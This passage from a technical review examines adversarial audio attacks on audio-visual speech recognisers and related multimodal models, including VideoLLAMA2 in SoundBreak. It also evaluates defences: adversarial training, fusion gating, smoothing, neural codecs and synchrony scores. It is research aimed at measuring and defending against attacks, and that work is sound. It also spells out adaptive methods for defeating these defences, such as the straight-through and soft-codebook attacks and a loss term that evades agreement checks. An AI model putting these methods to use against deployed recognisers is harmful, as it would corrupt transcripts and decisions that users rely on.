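With the video limit at 8, halving the audio limit cut the attack's success rate from 77% to 36%, a fall of 41 points. Halving the video limit instead cut it by only 11 points. This fits the evidence that fused models rely mostly on sound when it is clear. The comparison is loose, because there is no reason to treat a halved pixel limit as equivalent to a halved audio limit.

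The results also limit how often an audio-only attack could succeed against this model. A perturbation that leaves the video unchanged also satisfies a video limit of 4, so the best possible audio-only attack can't succeed more often than the best possible attack at that limit. If Ma and colleagues' attack came close to the best one, an audio-only attack on the GRID model would have succeeded at most about 66%, 19% and 2% of the time at the three audio limits.

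### Why this does not show that lips protect

The trend would appear even if unaltered lip video gave no protection against an attack, because every input that an attacker can alter is another way to cause errors. The trend therefore does not show that unaltered lip video protects a recogniser.

In the earlier log-odds example, clean sound contributed +4 in favour of "mat" over "rat", and the lips contributed +1. Suppose the attacker can now also shift the evidence from the lips, up to some maximum. To make the model choose "rat", the attacker has to shift the evidence from the sound by slightly more than the amounts below, which are given for this model and for one that gets no useful evidence from the true lips but still responds to altered pixels.

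| Largest shift in the evidence from the lips | Shift in sound needed: true lips contribute +1 | Shift in sound needed: true lips contribute 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 0 (audio-only attack) | 5 | 4 |

Fooling an audio-only recogniser would take a shift of 4. In both columns, the attack gets harder as the attacker loses control over the video. When the attacker can't alter the video at all, the first model is harder to fool than the audio-only recogniser, but the second gains nothing from lip reading. The second model is also easier to fool than the audio-only recogniser when the attacker can alter its video.

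Ma and colleagues would have needed a condition with untouched video and a matched audio-only recogniser under the same attack to tell the two cases apart. Their experiment had neither, since its purpose was to test a detector. Carlini and Wagner's results on DeepSpeech cannot serve as the baseline either, because that model had a different design and training data, and it transcribed open-ended English, whereas the GRID model transcribes a few fixed types of command.

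The trend can't safely be extended to a video limit of zero either. If the attacker needed another 2 dB for each further halving, the total would grow without bound as the limit approached zero. But the total must level off at whatever an audio-only attack requires, and two video limits are too few to show where.

### A very small vocabulary

GRID is an unusual test of speech recognition. Each command has a verb, a colour, a preposition, a letter, a digit and an adverb, in that order. There are 25 letters and ten digits to choose from but only four options in each of the other positions, which makes 51 words in all. A random command shares on average

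1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/25 + 1/10 + 1/4 = 1.14

words with any other. If the attacker's target is another GRID command, about one word in five is therefore already right before the attack begins.

The small vocabulary could distort the results in either direction. It may help the attacker, because the model has learned to expect a valid command and each position has few possible words. It may also make lip reading more useful than it would be in ordinary speech. For example, of the four colours, "blue", "green", "red" and "white", only "blue" starts with closed lips. The letters are harder to lip-read, since "b" and "p" look nearly the same.

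A model trained on GRID alone would also be unlikely to output a sentence such as "leave the door unlocked tonight", however the attacker altered the audio. Current recognisers can output almost any sentence, and those built on large language models are good at predicting which sentences are plausible. A success rate on GRID is therefore weak evidence of how easily an attacker could plant a sentence in a current recogniser's transcript.

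### Peak decibels are not SNR

The decibel figures in Ma and colleagues' paper do not measure signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). They follow Carlini and Wagner's measure, which compares the loudest sample of the perturbation with the loudest sample of the speech:

D = 20 log₁₀ (max|δ| / max|a|).

SNR compares overall amplitude across the clip. The two can differ a lot, because speech has brief peaks far above its average level, whereas a perturbation may stay near its limit for most of the clip. If C is the number of decibels by which a signal's peak exceeds its root-mean-square level, then

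SNR = −D − C(speech) + C(perturbation).

If the speech peaks 15 dB above its average level and the perturbation peaks only 5 dB above its own, a peak difference of −30 dB corresponds to an SNR of 20 dB. The perturbation then has ten times the energy that a reader would expect if they took the peak difference to mean an SNR of 30 dB.

The size of the audio limits suggests 16-bit audio, where samples run from −32,768 to 32,767. If so, and if the speech uses the full range, the three limits correspond to peak differences of about −30, −36 and −42 dB. With the same invented figures for speech and perturbation, the SNRs would be 20, 26 and 32 dB. Quieter speech would lower these SNRs.

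The GRID perturbations may therefore have been considerably louder than those at 35 to 40 dB that caused so many errors in Whisper. This wouldn't mean that the AVSR model was more robust, because a targeted attack usually needs a larger perturbation. But comparing the two sets of decibel figures directly could easily introduce an error of 10 dB, several times the effect of halving the video limit.

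### Later work

*DARE* ("Deceiving Audio-Visual speech Recognition model"; Mishra, Gupta and Gupta, 2021) presented another attack on AVSR. Its title doesn't specify an attack on the audio alone, so it can't be counted as a test of whether unaltered lip video helps against adversarial audio.

Rabie Ramadan's article on using deep learning to detect attacks on AVSR should not count as evidence, because the *International Journal of Speech Technology* retracted it in 2022. According to the *Retraction Note* (2022), the editor-in-chief no longer had confidence in the article's results and conclusions. Ramadan disagreed with the retraction.

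More recent research mostly covers either audio-visual recognition in noise or adversarial attacks on audio-only recognisers. In *VIB-AVSR*, Arora, Singh and colleagues (2026) aim to make AVSR models based on large language models more robust to noise. Their co-authors include Petridis and Pantic, who worked on the 2019 attacks. Liao and colleagues published an attack on audio-only recognisers in June 2026. *SoundBreak* (2026) attacks only the sound of models that also receive video, but these are general audio-video-language models, not lip-reading recognisers.

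In the overview table of Wen and colleagues' 2025 survey of audio-visual attacks, all the speech recognition entries concern audio-only models. But the table omits Ma and colleagues' attacks and DARE, so it could also be missing an audio-only attack on AVSR. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025), which deals with event recognition, describes research on the adversarial robustness of audio-visual models in general as relatively limited.

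One reason for the gap may be that in AVSR research, "robust" usually means robust to noise. Testing against noise is also easier than running a white-box attack, which needs access to the model's parameters and many rounds of optimisation for every clip.

### The missing experiment

A controlled test would start with three recognisers trained as similarly as possible. AV-HuBERT would be a good base for them, because Shi and colleagues have already fine-tuned the same pre-trained network with and without video. A third version, fine-tuned with the audio replaced by zeros, would be the lip-only baseline. The audio-visual and audio-only versions are almost equally accurate on clean LRS3 speech, so neither would start with much of an advantage. Ideally, researchers would train each version several times, because training runs can differ by chance.

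The video input needs controls too:

| Recogniser | Video | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Audio-only | None | Measures the damage without lip reading |
| AVSR | The speaker's real lips | Measures the damage with intact lips |
| AVSR | Lips from another clip | Tests whether any resistance depends on what the lips show |
| AVSR | Blank | Tests whether it comes from the trained network itself |
| Lip-only | The speaker's real lips | Measures what ignoring the sound would achieve |

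The third and fourth rows matter because an AVSR model might resist an attack for reasons unrelated to lip reading, such as better audio features learned in training. That resistance should persist when the lip video is blank. Mismatched or missing video can also cause errors without any attack, so researchers would have to measure those errors separately.

The attacker would run a separate untargeted attack for each clip and each row that uses sound, changing only the sound, at a set SNR. Testing SNRs from 20 to 50 dB in steps of 5 would cover both perturbations that listeners might notice and very faint ones. Comparing the results with those for random noise at the same SNRs would show how much of the damage comes from optimization.

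Research on related tasks already provides templates for such attacks. *Push-Pull* (2022) studies active speaker detection, the task of deciding who in a video is talking. It defines audio-only, visual-only and joint attacks, and the audio-only attack sets the video perturbation budget to zero. Tian and Xu's *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?* (2021) takes a similar approach in event recognition.

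### Making sure the attack is strong enough

The greatest risk in this experiment is a weak attack on the audio-visual recogniser, which would make lip reading appear to help. The researchers should continue optimizing the attacks until extra steps no longer raise the word error rate of either recogniser. Giving both the same number of steps isn't enough, because the audio-visual recogniser may take longer to attack.

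Researchers should also start the search for a perturbation from several points and keep the most damaging result. The attack on the AVSR model could start from a perturbation that already defeats the audio-only recogniser, and the attack on the audio-only recogniser could start from one that defeats the AVSR model. A perturbation found for the audio-only recogniser might fail on the AVSR model at first but succeed after a few more steps of the search, which would show that the original failure came from poor transfer.

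A joint attack on audio and video should do at least as much damage as an audio-only attack with the same audio limit, because the attacker can always leave the video unchanged. If it does less, the optimization has failed.

AV-HuBERT's audio input is features that describe how much energy the sound has at different frequencies, rather than the raw waveform. The attacker therefore has to compute gradients back through the feature extraction step to the waveform. If the attacker perturbed the features directly, the result might not correspond to any sound that a loudspeaker could play, and its SNR would have no clear meaning.

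Finally, the loss is calculated as if the earlier pieces of the transcript were correct, whereas a working recogniser continues from its own output. The final score should therefore come from the complete transcript that the recogniser produces by itself.

### Measuring a benefit

The WERs at each SNR would show whether the AVSR model makes fewer errors than the audio-only one. The researchers could measure the gain in decibels by finding the highest SNR at which the attack still works on each clip.

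The attacked AVSR model should also do no worse than the lip-only version at any SNR tested. Chang and colleagues proposed the corresponding condition for video in *On Robustness to Missing Video for Audiovisual Speech Recognition* (2023), arguing that losing video frames should not make an AVSR model worse than an audio-only one.

A targeted attack could show more directly whether the lips are responsible for a gain. For "bring the mat in from the porch", the attacker could aim for the same sentence with "bat" in one run and "rat" in another. Invented figures show what to look for:

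| Target word | Highest SNR that defeats the audio-only recogniser | Highest SNR that defeats the AVSR model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bat" | 42 dB | 42 dB | 0 dB |
| "rat" | 40 dB | 37 dB | 3 dB |

The audio-only column is necessary because one of the two words may be easier for an attacker to make a recogniser output, even without video. If the gain is consistently larger for words that look different on the lips from the true word, lip reading is the likely cause. A similar gain for words that look alike would suggest that the AVSR model is harder to attack for some other reason.

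Because the researchers test both recognisers on the same clips, they can compare the results clip by clip. Suppose a targeted attack on 100 clips has the same outcome for both recognisers on 80. Of the other 20, it succeeds against the audio-only recogniser alone on 15 and against the AVSR model alone on 5. If lip reading made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. Detecting a benefit of only one or two decibels could easily require several hundred clips, with enough speakers that a few who are easy to lip-read don't determine the result.

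## Audio-only attacks on other audio-visual systems

Models that recognise events or answer questions about videos can fail badly when an attacker changes only the sound. In event recognition, a model given attacked sound and untouched video can do far worse than a model that uses the video alone. But the largest failures involve perturbations much louder than those that defeat speech recognisers. A very faint perturbation had almost no effect on a model that detects who is speaking.

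### Recognising instruments and activities

In *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, Tian and Xu attacked models that name the event in a short clip. Each clip provides six seconds of sound and one still frame from the middle. The models have to identify which of 11 instruments someone is playing in the MIT-MUSIC dataset, and which of 27 activities, such as tap dancing or ripping paper, is taking place in Kinetics-Sounds. Tian and Xu trained a fused model, which uses both sound and image, and audio-only and video-only models for comparison.

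They attacked the audio with three gradient-based methods. The weakest takes a single step and the other two take ten. The strongest adds momentum, so each step partly continues in the direction of earlier ones.

| Dataset | Fused model, clean (%) | Sound attacked, one step (%) | Sound attacked, ten steps (%) | Sound attacked, ten steps with momentum (%) | Video-only model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
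| MIT-MUSIC | 88.46 | 50.00 | 13.46 | 6.73 | 81.73 |
| Kinetics-Sounds | 72.42 | 33.38 | 6.22 | 3.87 | 66.08 |

On MIT-MUSIC, adding clean sound to video raised accuracy by about 7 points. Attacking the sound reduced accuracy to as little as 6.73%, below the 9% expected from random guessing. On Kinetics-Sounds, the strongest attack reduced accuracy to about chance. A model that ignored the sound would have kept its full video-only accuracy on both datasets. The MIT-MUSIC test set has only 104 videos, but the gaps are much too large to be explained by the small sample.

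A comparison with the audio-only model shows that video gave some protection. In another set of tests, Tian and Xu used the momentum attack again and capped the change to each audio sample at 0.06. They included a third dataset, AVE, which has 28 kinds of event.

| Dataset | Audio-only model, attacked (%) | Fused model, sound attacked (%) | Video-only model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-MUSIC | 0.00 | 20.19 | 81.73 |
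| Kinetics-Sounds | 0.10 | 11.18 | 66.08 |
| AVE | 0.00 | 15.17 | 65.17 |

The fused model made fewer errors than the audio-only model, but its accuracy was only a sixth to a quarter of the video-only model's. If AVSR behaved the same way, lip reading would reduce errors under attack, but the transcript would still be much worse than one produced by lip reading alone.

These perturbations were probably loud. If the waveform runs from −1 to 1, as is usual, a cap of 0.06 is three times the largest cap in Prescott and colleagues' Whisper test, and most listeners would have noticed a perturbation of that smaller size. For a recording with a typical amplitude of 0.1, a perturbation that stayed at the 0.06 cap throughout would have a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of about 4 dB. Tian and Xu also varied the size of the attack and found that the fused model fell below the video-only model as the perturbation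 grew. Their accuracy figures are therefore of little use for predicting the effect of an attack at 40 dB.

### How fusion can do worse than video alone

Tian and Xu's main model turns the sound into 512 numbers and the image into another 512, joins them end to end and uses a single layer to score each instrument. The violin's lead over the flute is the sum of a part from the sound and a part from the image, like the evidence for "mat" over "rat" in the earlier example. If an attacker shifts the part from the sound far enough towards the flute, the model answers "flute" even though the part from the image has not changed.

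This layer does not keep the audio's contribution within the range it had during training. The weights suit ordinary recordings, where sound and image mostly agree. An attacked stream can therefore outweigh the other one, even if it adds only a few points to clean accuracy.

The audio encoder also helps the attacker. Each of its 512 features is the largest value over the six-second clip, so raising a feature at one moment can raise it for the whole clip.

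Tian and Xu also compared five ways of combining the streams on MIT-MUSIC, using the single-step attack. When the sound was attacked, joining the features end to end gave the highest accuracy, 51.92%, and adding them together gave 35.58%. FiLM gave the lowest, 28.85%. It multiplies the visual features by numbers computed from the sound, so attacked sound can distort the visual evidence as well as add false evidence. Stronger attacks might change this ranking, but *Audio-Visual Event Recognition through the lens of Adversary* (2020) also reports that later fusion resisted attacks better than early fusion. If the same holds for speech, AV-HuBERT, which fuses early, would be more vulnerable than Auto-AVSR.

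Adding more untouched inputs does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) attacked models with three inputs, such as one that recognises kitchen activities from images, motion and sound. An attack on any one input could outweigh correct information from the other two, because fusion combines features rather than taking a majority vote among the inputs. A three-input model did not always do better than a single-input model under the same attack.

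### When the model relies mainly on video

The damage depends on how much the model relies on the attacked input. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Large-scale Audio Visual Learning*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2022) also tested a fused model on Kinetics-Sounds. An audio-only attack lowered its accuracy only from 86.5% to 85.6%, while a video-only attack lowered it to 6.6%.

They ran the same attacks on AudioSet, a large collection of YouTube clips with labels for 527 kinds of sound, where audio matters more. The score is mean average precision (mAP), which is high when the model ranks clips containing a given sound above clips without it.

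| Model on AudioSet | Clean mAP | mAP with sound attacked | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-only | 0.383 | 0.183 | 52% |
| Fused | 0.427 | 0.310 | 27% |

This is some of the best evidence from event recognition that untouched video can limit the damage. But the comparison isn't controlled, because the audio-only model appears to be a different network from the audio branch of the fused model. Li and colleagues also give no video-only score, so the fused model may still have done worse than it would have with video alone.

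Two differences might explain why the Kinetics-Sounds results differ so sharply. Li and colleagues' model uses moving video, whereas Tian and Xu's uses a single frame. They also limited attack size differently: Li and colleagues limited the total change to frequency features, and Tian and Xu limited the change to each waveform sample. Li and colleagues attribute the resistance to the dominance of video in that task. Most AVSR models rely more on sound when it is clear, so AudioSet is the closer comparison for speech.

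### Answering questions about videos

In *SoundBreak*, Hussain and colleagues attacked the audio input of models that answer questions about videos. Their main target was VideoLLAMA2, which converts sound and video into tokens for a large language model. Llama-AVSR combines its inputs in a similar way, so the architecture, at least, is relevant to speech recognition.

The researchers started from a recording of bells and optimized a single ten-second sound over many training clips. They then added this sound to every test clip, repeating it when the clip was longer. Such an attack is weaker than one fitted to each clip, but an attacker can prepare it without knowing what the recording will contain.

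They tried six objectives, separately and together. The success rate is the share of correct answers that became wrong. The table shows this rate for AVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, and the effect of the same perturbations on Whisper large-v2.

| What the attacker optimized | Scale-invariant SNR (dB) | Success on AVQA (%) | Rise in Whisper's WER (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the probability of the right answer | −11.48 | 10.27 | 97.2 |
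| Change the audio encoder's output | −1.77 | 89.12 | 95.9 |
| Reduce attention to the video | −1.02 | 18.72 | 10.0 |
| Increase attention to the sound | 0.33 | 56.21 | 4.7 |
| Make attention random | 0.05 | 17.24 | 6.2 |
| Change the language model's internal states | 0.56 | 15.13 | 3.6 |
| All six together | −6.23 | 96.03 | 49.1 |

The combined attack lowered VideoLLAMA2's accuracy on AVQA from 95.6% to 3.9%. This is probably below chance for multiple-choice questions, which suggests the attack did more than remove useful sound. The attack also roughly tripled the model's attention to the sound, while attention to the video fell by only about a seventh. Changing the audio encoder's output worked almost as well with a much smaller shift in attention, so an attacker may not need to shift the model's attention away from the video if the false evidence in the sound is strong enough.

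Hussain and colleagues describe perturbations as causing low distortion if their scale-invariant SNR, which ignores changes in overall volume, is above 0 dB. This criterion is loose, because a perturbation at 0 dB has 3,000 to 10,000 times the energy of one at 35 to 40 dB. The combined attack still doesn't meet it, because its perturbation has about four times the energy of the original sound. Among the attacks that meet it, the highest success rate is 56.21%.

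Loudness alone does not explain the failures, though. Attacks meant to change the encoder's output succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 19% for attacks meant to reduce attention to the video, even though the two required perturbations within 1 dB of each other.

The same perturbations were much less effective on Music-AVQA, which asks about musical performances. The combined attack succeeded on only 13.80% of its questions. Hussain and colleagues had optimized the perturbation on AVQA, so this low rate does not show that the model is robust on music. When they optimized a perturbation on Music-AVQA to change the encoder's output, it succeeded on 89.07% of the music questions but only 2.30% of those in AVQA.

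Some other low figures also reflect weak attacks. Attacks that aimed to lower the probability of the right answer succeeded 10.27% of the time after 300,000 updates on 2,000 clips, but 93.15% after 500,000 updates on 10,000 clips. Attacks with this objective changed only 4 to 5% of the correct answers from two newer models, Qwen 2.5 Omni and Qwen 3 Omni. These models may be more robust, or the attacks may have needed to run longer. The version of *SoundBreak* published in July 2026 covers a fourth model and reports that the attacks still work with simulated room acoustics.

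AVQA is an imperfect comparison with speech mainly because many of its questions need both sound and video. A video of a speaker's lips contains a partial record of the spoken words, but the images in AVQA may not contain the answer at all. A wrong answer therefore doesn't show that the model failed to use good visual evidence.

### Whether Whisper responds mainly to loudness

Hussain and colleagues' figures contradict their conclusion, drawn from the Whisper results, that speech recognisers respond mainly to the size of a perturbation. The combined perturbation had nearly three times the energy of the one that changed the encoder's output, but it raised Whisper's word error rate (WER) by half as much. Another perturbation, less than 1 dB quieter than the encoder one, raised WER by 10 points, compared with 96 for the encoder one.

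The form of the perturbation evidently mattered. Changing VideoLLAMA2's encoder output may have disrupted features that other audio encoders also use. The same perturbation noticeably altered the output of both Qwen models' encoders, which resemble Whisper's.

The test also doesn't measure how Whisper responds to an attack designed for it, because the researchers optimized these perturbations against VideoLLAMA2 and didn't fit them to individual utterances. An unfitted perturbation acts more like noise, so its loudness should matter more. When attackers fit a perturbation to both Whisper and the utterance, Whisper makes many errors even at 40 dB.

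### Detecting who is speaking

Active speaker detection is closer to AVSR because the model has to match lips and voice over time. In *Push-Pull*, Chen and colleagues attacked TalkNet, which takes video of one face and the accompanying audio and decides, frame by frame, whether that person is speaking. It needs both inputs because people also move their mouths to eat, grin or lick their lips, and the voice in the audio may be someone else's.

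Chen and colleagues selected 450 clips that TalkNet had classified correctly, half of them with the person speaking, so its mAP started at 100%. An audio-only attack lowered it to 99%, a video-only attack to 77% and a joint attack to 65.2%.

The audio perturbation was capped at 0.0005 per sample on a scale from −1 to 1. For speech with a typical amplitude of 0.1, this would mean an SNR of at least 46 dB, making the perturbation fainter than those in the 35 to 40 dB attacks on Whisper. TalkNet's resistance is still notable, because a cap only twice as large was enough to do serious damage to Whisper base in Prescott and colleagues' test.

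Chen and colleagues suggest that audio attacks are weaker because a clip has far fewer sound samples than pixels. This would apply to AVSR too. The two-second clip described earlier has 32,000 audio samples and about 460,000 pixels. But faint perturbations to the same number of samples defeat audio-only speech recognisers, so the sample count can't be the whole explanation.

The task may account for more of the difference. A closed, motionless mouth is strong evidence that the person isn't speaking, whatever the sound, so TalkNet may rely heavily on video. To fool it, an attacker also has to make a voice seem absent or out of step with the lips, or make someone else's voice seem to match them. Damaging a transcript only requires changing which words the voice appears to say. Changing "mat" to "bat", for example, makes the transcript wrong but doesn't affect whether the person is speaking.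 TalkNet's result is therefore little reassurance about word errors, even though its task requires synchronised lips and sound.

### How far the results apply to speech

The instrument results are discouraging partly because the untouched video was so informative. A single frame was enough to identify the instrument in 82% of clips. The best lip-reading model in Jain and Harte's test of isolated words identified only 35% of the words, although sentence context makes lip reading much more accurate on LRS3. Sound was the weaker input on MIT-MUSIC, where the audio-only model scored 59.62% on clean clips, yet attacking the sound still overrode the video. In AVSR, the attacker would control the input that the model usually relies on more.

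Speech recognition could be harder to attack than instrument recognition because the lips provide evidence throughout the clip. A picture of a violinist is consistent with any moment of violin music, and Tian and Xu's model doesn't compare the timing of sound and image. An AVSR model gets 150 views of the mouth from six seconds of video at 25 frames per second. To make it transcribe a chosen sentence, the attacker has to overcome every visible conflict between that sentence and the mouth shapes, whereas a false instrument label requires only one wrong decision for the whole clip.

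The video constrains an attacker much less if the attacker only wants errors, because any wrong words that fit the mouth shapes are enough. How much it constrains the attacker also depends on whether the fused decoder has learned to give less weight to sound that contradicts the lips.

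## What could make lip reading protect against attacked audio

An audio-only attack succeeds when the false evidence in the sound outweighs the true evidence from the lips. Developers could try to prevent this by training the recogniser on attacked sound, cleaning the sound before combining it with the video, weighting the two streams by how well they agree, or checking the sound against the lips and ignoring the sound when they conflict.

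Most of the evidence on these changes comes from audio-only recognisers and other audio-visual tasks. Only one experiment below, a test of a synchronisation detector, used attacked AVSR models, and the attacker had altered the video as well as the audio.

A defence also has to work against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker can run an adaptive attack, which computes gradients through both the defence and the recogniser. Some defences that stop ordinary attacks fail against adaptive ones.

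### Training on attacked sound

Adversarial training puts an attack inside every training step. The training program computes a perturbation that raises the current model's loss, then adjusts the weights so that the model gets the words right anyway. For audio-only attacks, the aim would be to

minimize, over the weights θ, the average of max L(f_θ(a + δ, v), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where a is the sound, v the untouched video and y the true transcript.

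This should teach a model to rely on lip movements more than training on noisy audio does. In the earlier log-odds example, the attack towards "rat" gives the loss a slope of size 0.95 with respect to the visual evidence, about three and a half times as large as in heavy noise. The visual encoder would therefore learn most from attacked clips. But if the attack targets "bat", stronger visual evidence can't help, and the model can improve only by making its audio encoder more robust to the attack.

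In *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues tried adversarial training on eight event-recognition models, using Kinetics-Sounds. Computing a separate perturbation for every moment of every clip is slow, so they divided each clip into segments, computed one perturbation per segment from a sample of its moments, and applied it to the whole segment. They also trained in cycles that each began with weak attacks and ended with strong ones.

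The researchers then attacked the trained models with full access to their parameters. Models trained on attacked clips resisted better than models with other defences by 10.9 percentage points, and the researchers' own version beat the next best by an average of 2.28 points.

These attacks altered sound and video together, both in training and in the test. Nothing in such training specifically rewards a model for relying on the video when the two conflict. Attacking only the sound during training would do so, but the resulting model might be more vulnerable to attacks on the video.

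An attacker can use a type of perturbation that the model was not trained on, as Liao and colleagues did against a version of Whisper small trained on attacked speech. Lip reading might help against unfamiliar attacks if the model had learned to favour the lips over any sound that contradicts them. It would help less if training had only made the audio encoder resistant to one type of perturbation.

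### Retraining only the fusion

Yang and colleagues left the encoders as they were and trained only the part of the model that combines them. Their models take three inputs. A small "odd-one-out" network compares the features from all three and estimates four probabilities: that an attacker has altered the first input, the second, the third, or none of them. The model also computes four versions of the combined features. Three of these each leave out one input, and the fourth uses everything. The final features are a weighted average,

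z = o₁e₁ + o₂e₂ + o₃e₃ + o₄e₄,

where e₁ is the version without input 1, o₁ is the probability that input 1 is the attacked one, and so on. If the network puts 90% on the sound, then 90% of the result comes from the version that leaves the sound out.

During training, the researchers attacked each input in turn, always targeting the complete defended model. The table shows results for using images, motion and sound to recognise verbs such as "cut" or "wash" in kitchen videos.

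| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy with sound attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Features joined end to end, ordinary training | 59.0 | 0.1 |
| Gated fusion, trained on attacked inputs | 60.9 | 21.3 |
| Odd-one-out fusion, trained on attacked inputs | 61.5 | 46.5 |
| Images and motion only | – | 53.9 |

The odd-one-out model recovered most of what the images and motion could provide, without losing accuracy on clean clips. It did more than twice as well as a gated fusion model also trained on attacked inputs, which suggests that explicitly comparing the inputs helps. It was still 7.4 points worse than a model that never received the sound. The attacker knew the defence but took only ten optimization steps, so a longer attack might have done more damage.

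Retraining only the fusion can mean training a small share of the parameters. The share was 3.3% in a model that detects cars and pedestrians, but about two thirds in the kitchen model. This approach would suit recognisers built on a large pre-trained encoder such as Whisper's. However, the audio encoder stays as vulnerable as before, so the model's main defence is to discard the sound.

Identifying and discarding the altered input works less well for speech. When an attacker alters one of the kitchen model's three inputs, comparing it with the other two can identify it. An AVSR model has only sound and lips, so a disagreement between them isn't enough to identify which is wrong. Discarding the sound also reduces an AVSR model's accuracy far more than discarding one input does for the kitchen model, because lips alone give a much worse transcript than clean sound does.

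### Cleaning the sound before fusion

Another approach is to remove the perturbation before fusing the audio with the video. Several noise-robust systems already have a suitable place for this. *Purification Before Fusion* (2026) describes a recogniser trained jointly with an enhancement module that refines noisy audio features before fusion.

There is no obvious reason to expect a module built for noise to remove an optimized perturbation. The module learns how speech with babble or music differs from clean speech, whereas a perturbation at 40 dB changes the sound very little. The module is also another neural network with usable gradients, so an attacker can optimize through it, as researchers have already done with stand-alone enhancement systems.

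In randomized smoothing, the defender takes nearly the opposite approach and adds a random hiss to every recording before the recogniser processes it. Olivier and Raj tested this on Whisper base in *There is more than one kind of robustness*. The standard deviation in the table measures the amplitude of the hiss.

| Standard deviation of added hiss | Clean WER (%) | WER under attack at 40 dB (%) | WER under attack at 35 dB (%) |
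|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 80.4 | 90.3 |
| 0.02 | 9.6 | 21.4 | 35.6 |
| 0.03 | 18.9 | 27.8 | 37.6 |

The weaker hiss removed well over half of the errors under attack but nearly tripled the errors on clean speech. The stronger hiss was worse than the weaker one in every column.

Adding hiss would not help in the earlier linear example, because the attacker's shift in the score would remain and the noise would only scatter results around it. But real networks are not linear, and an optimized perturbation may depend on a precise pattern of sample values that random noise disrupts. The method can also come with a mathematical guarantee, but Olivier and Raj point out that the guarantee covers only perturbations of limited total energy, which excludes some published attacks.

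An attacker who expects smoothing can optimize the average loss over many random samples of hiss to find a perturbation that works with most of them. Olivier and Raj don't say whether their attack did this. If it didn't, the table's error rates under attack are too low.

Lip reading's known benefit in noise could also carry over to attacks most directly through smoothing. For speech with a typical amplitude of 0.1, the hiss that smoothing adds gives an SNR of 14 dB at an amplitude of 0.02 and about 10.5 dB at 0.03. An audio-visual recogniser should make fewer errors in that hiss than an audio-only one, so smoothing should reduce its accuracy on clean speech less. If the effective gain of 4.6 dB that AV-HuBERT showed in loud babble also held here, the defender could add hiss with 1.7 times the amplitude at the same clean WER. Lip reading would then allow a stronger defence, even if the recogniser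 never learned to rely less on attacked sound. Testing this would require an adaptive attack on smoothed recognisers with and without video.

### Neural codecs

A neural codec is a network that compresses sound. Its encoder turns each short stretch of audio into a vector and replaces that vector with the closest entry in a fixed list, called a codebook. It then matches the remaining error to an entry in a second codebook, and so on. A decoder rebuilds the waveform from the chosen entries. A small perturbation may leave many of these choices unchanged, and then little of it remains in the rebuilt sound.

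Prescott and colleagues passed attacked recordings through three neural codecs and two conventional ones before transcription. The attacker had optimized the perturbations against the recogniser alone and could change each sample by at most 0.001.

| Codec | Whisper base: WER (%) | wav2vec 2.0 base: WER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5 | 10.1 |
| MP3 | 19.6 | 17.5 |
| Opus | 19.2 | 16.7 |
| EnCodec | 10.5 | 5.7 |
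| DAC | 11.1 | 6.3 |
| Mimi | 8.9 | 5.2 |

The neural codecs removed about three quarters of Whisper's errors. MP3 and Opus helped Whisper less, and they made wav2vec 2.0 perform worse than it did with no codec.

Attacking through a codec is hard because the codec picks the closest entry, and a tiny change to the input usually leaves that choice the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. One standard workaround is to compute gradients as if the codec passed sound through unchanged. With this method and a cap of 0.005, Whisper behind EnCodec had a WER of only 7.1%, lower than the 10.5% from the attack that ignored the codec and had a cap one fifth the size. An attacker who knows more and can change the audio more should not do worse, so the low WER reflects a failed optimization more than a strong defence.

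Prescott and colleagues then replaced the all-or-nothing choice of codebook entry with a weighted average of entries while computing the attack, and gradually sharpened the weights until they approached a single choice. They still ran the final test on the real codec. This attack caused many more errors when the codec used few or a moderate number of codebooks, and it largely removed the earlier advantage of a moderate number. The researchers did not tune the attack for each codec, so a stronger one may exist.

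In an audio-visual recogniser, a codec would leave the lip features untouched and might force the attacker to use a larger perturbation, which would be more likely to conflict with the lip movements if the target word looks different from the spoken one. Prescott and colleagues' recognisers received no video, so whether the two effects add up is an open question.

### Weighting the streams by agreement

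A recogniser that measures how well the audio matches the speaker's lip movements, rather than how loud the noise is, still needs a rule for what to do when they match poorly.

Two recent designs use opposite rules. The router-gated version of AV-HuBERT described earlier admits more visual information when sound and lips disagree. *M2S-AVSR* has a gate designed to admit less. It projects the audio and visual features into a shared space, measures the distance D between them over a few neighbouring time steps, and computes a synchrony score,

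g = 1 / (1 + D).

A distance of 0.25 gives a score of 0.8, and a distance of 3 gives 0.25. A second score estimates video quality from the video alone. The model combines the two scores using learned weights to set how much visual information enters the decoder.

Giving the lip video less weight makes sense if the video is delayed or the speaker's face is partly hidden, and it works well in noise. On LRS3, with babble at 0 dB, either score alone cut the WER from 5.43% to about 2.9%, and both together cut it to 2.84%. Under an audio-only attack, though, the same rule would give the decoder less of the lip video, which is the only reliable evidence. If the attack shifted the sound of "mat" towards "rat", the sound would match the closed lips of "mat" less closely, and the synchrony score would fall.

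A better rule could use the same two scores. If the video quality is high and the agreement is low, the audio is more likely to be at fault than the video, and the recogniser should rely more on the lips. If the video quality is low, it should rely more on the audio. The video quality score doesn't depend on the audio, so an attacker who alters only the audio could not change it. *M2S-AVSR* doesn't report testing such a rule or attacked audio.

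The synchrony score would also need different training. Its developers trained it on pairs in which the sound and video were out of step, so it detects delays, but an attacked recording keeps its original timing. Training pairs with the right timing but the wrong words would resemble attacked recordings more closely, particularly if the wrong words came from real attacks.

There is some evidence that attacks disturb agreement. When Zhang and colleagues compared four attacks on event recognisers, those that transferred better to other models also left the audio and visual features less similar. They then designed an attack that reduces the similarity deliberately. An attacker facing an agreement-based defence could reverse the sign of that term and look for a perturbation that changes the answer while keeping the features similar:

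maximize L(f(a + δ, v), y) + λ cos(features of a + δ, features of v),

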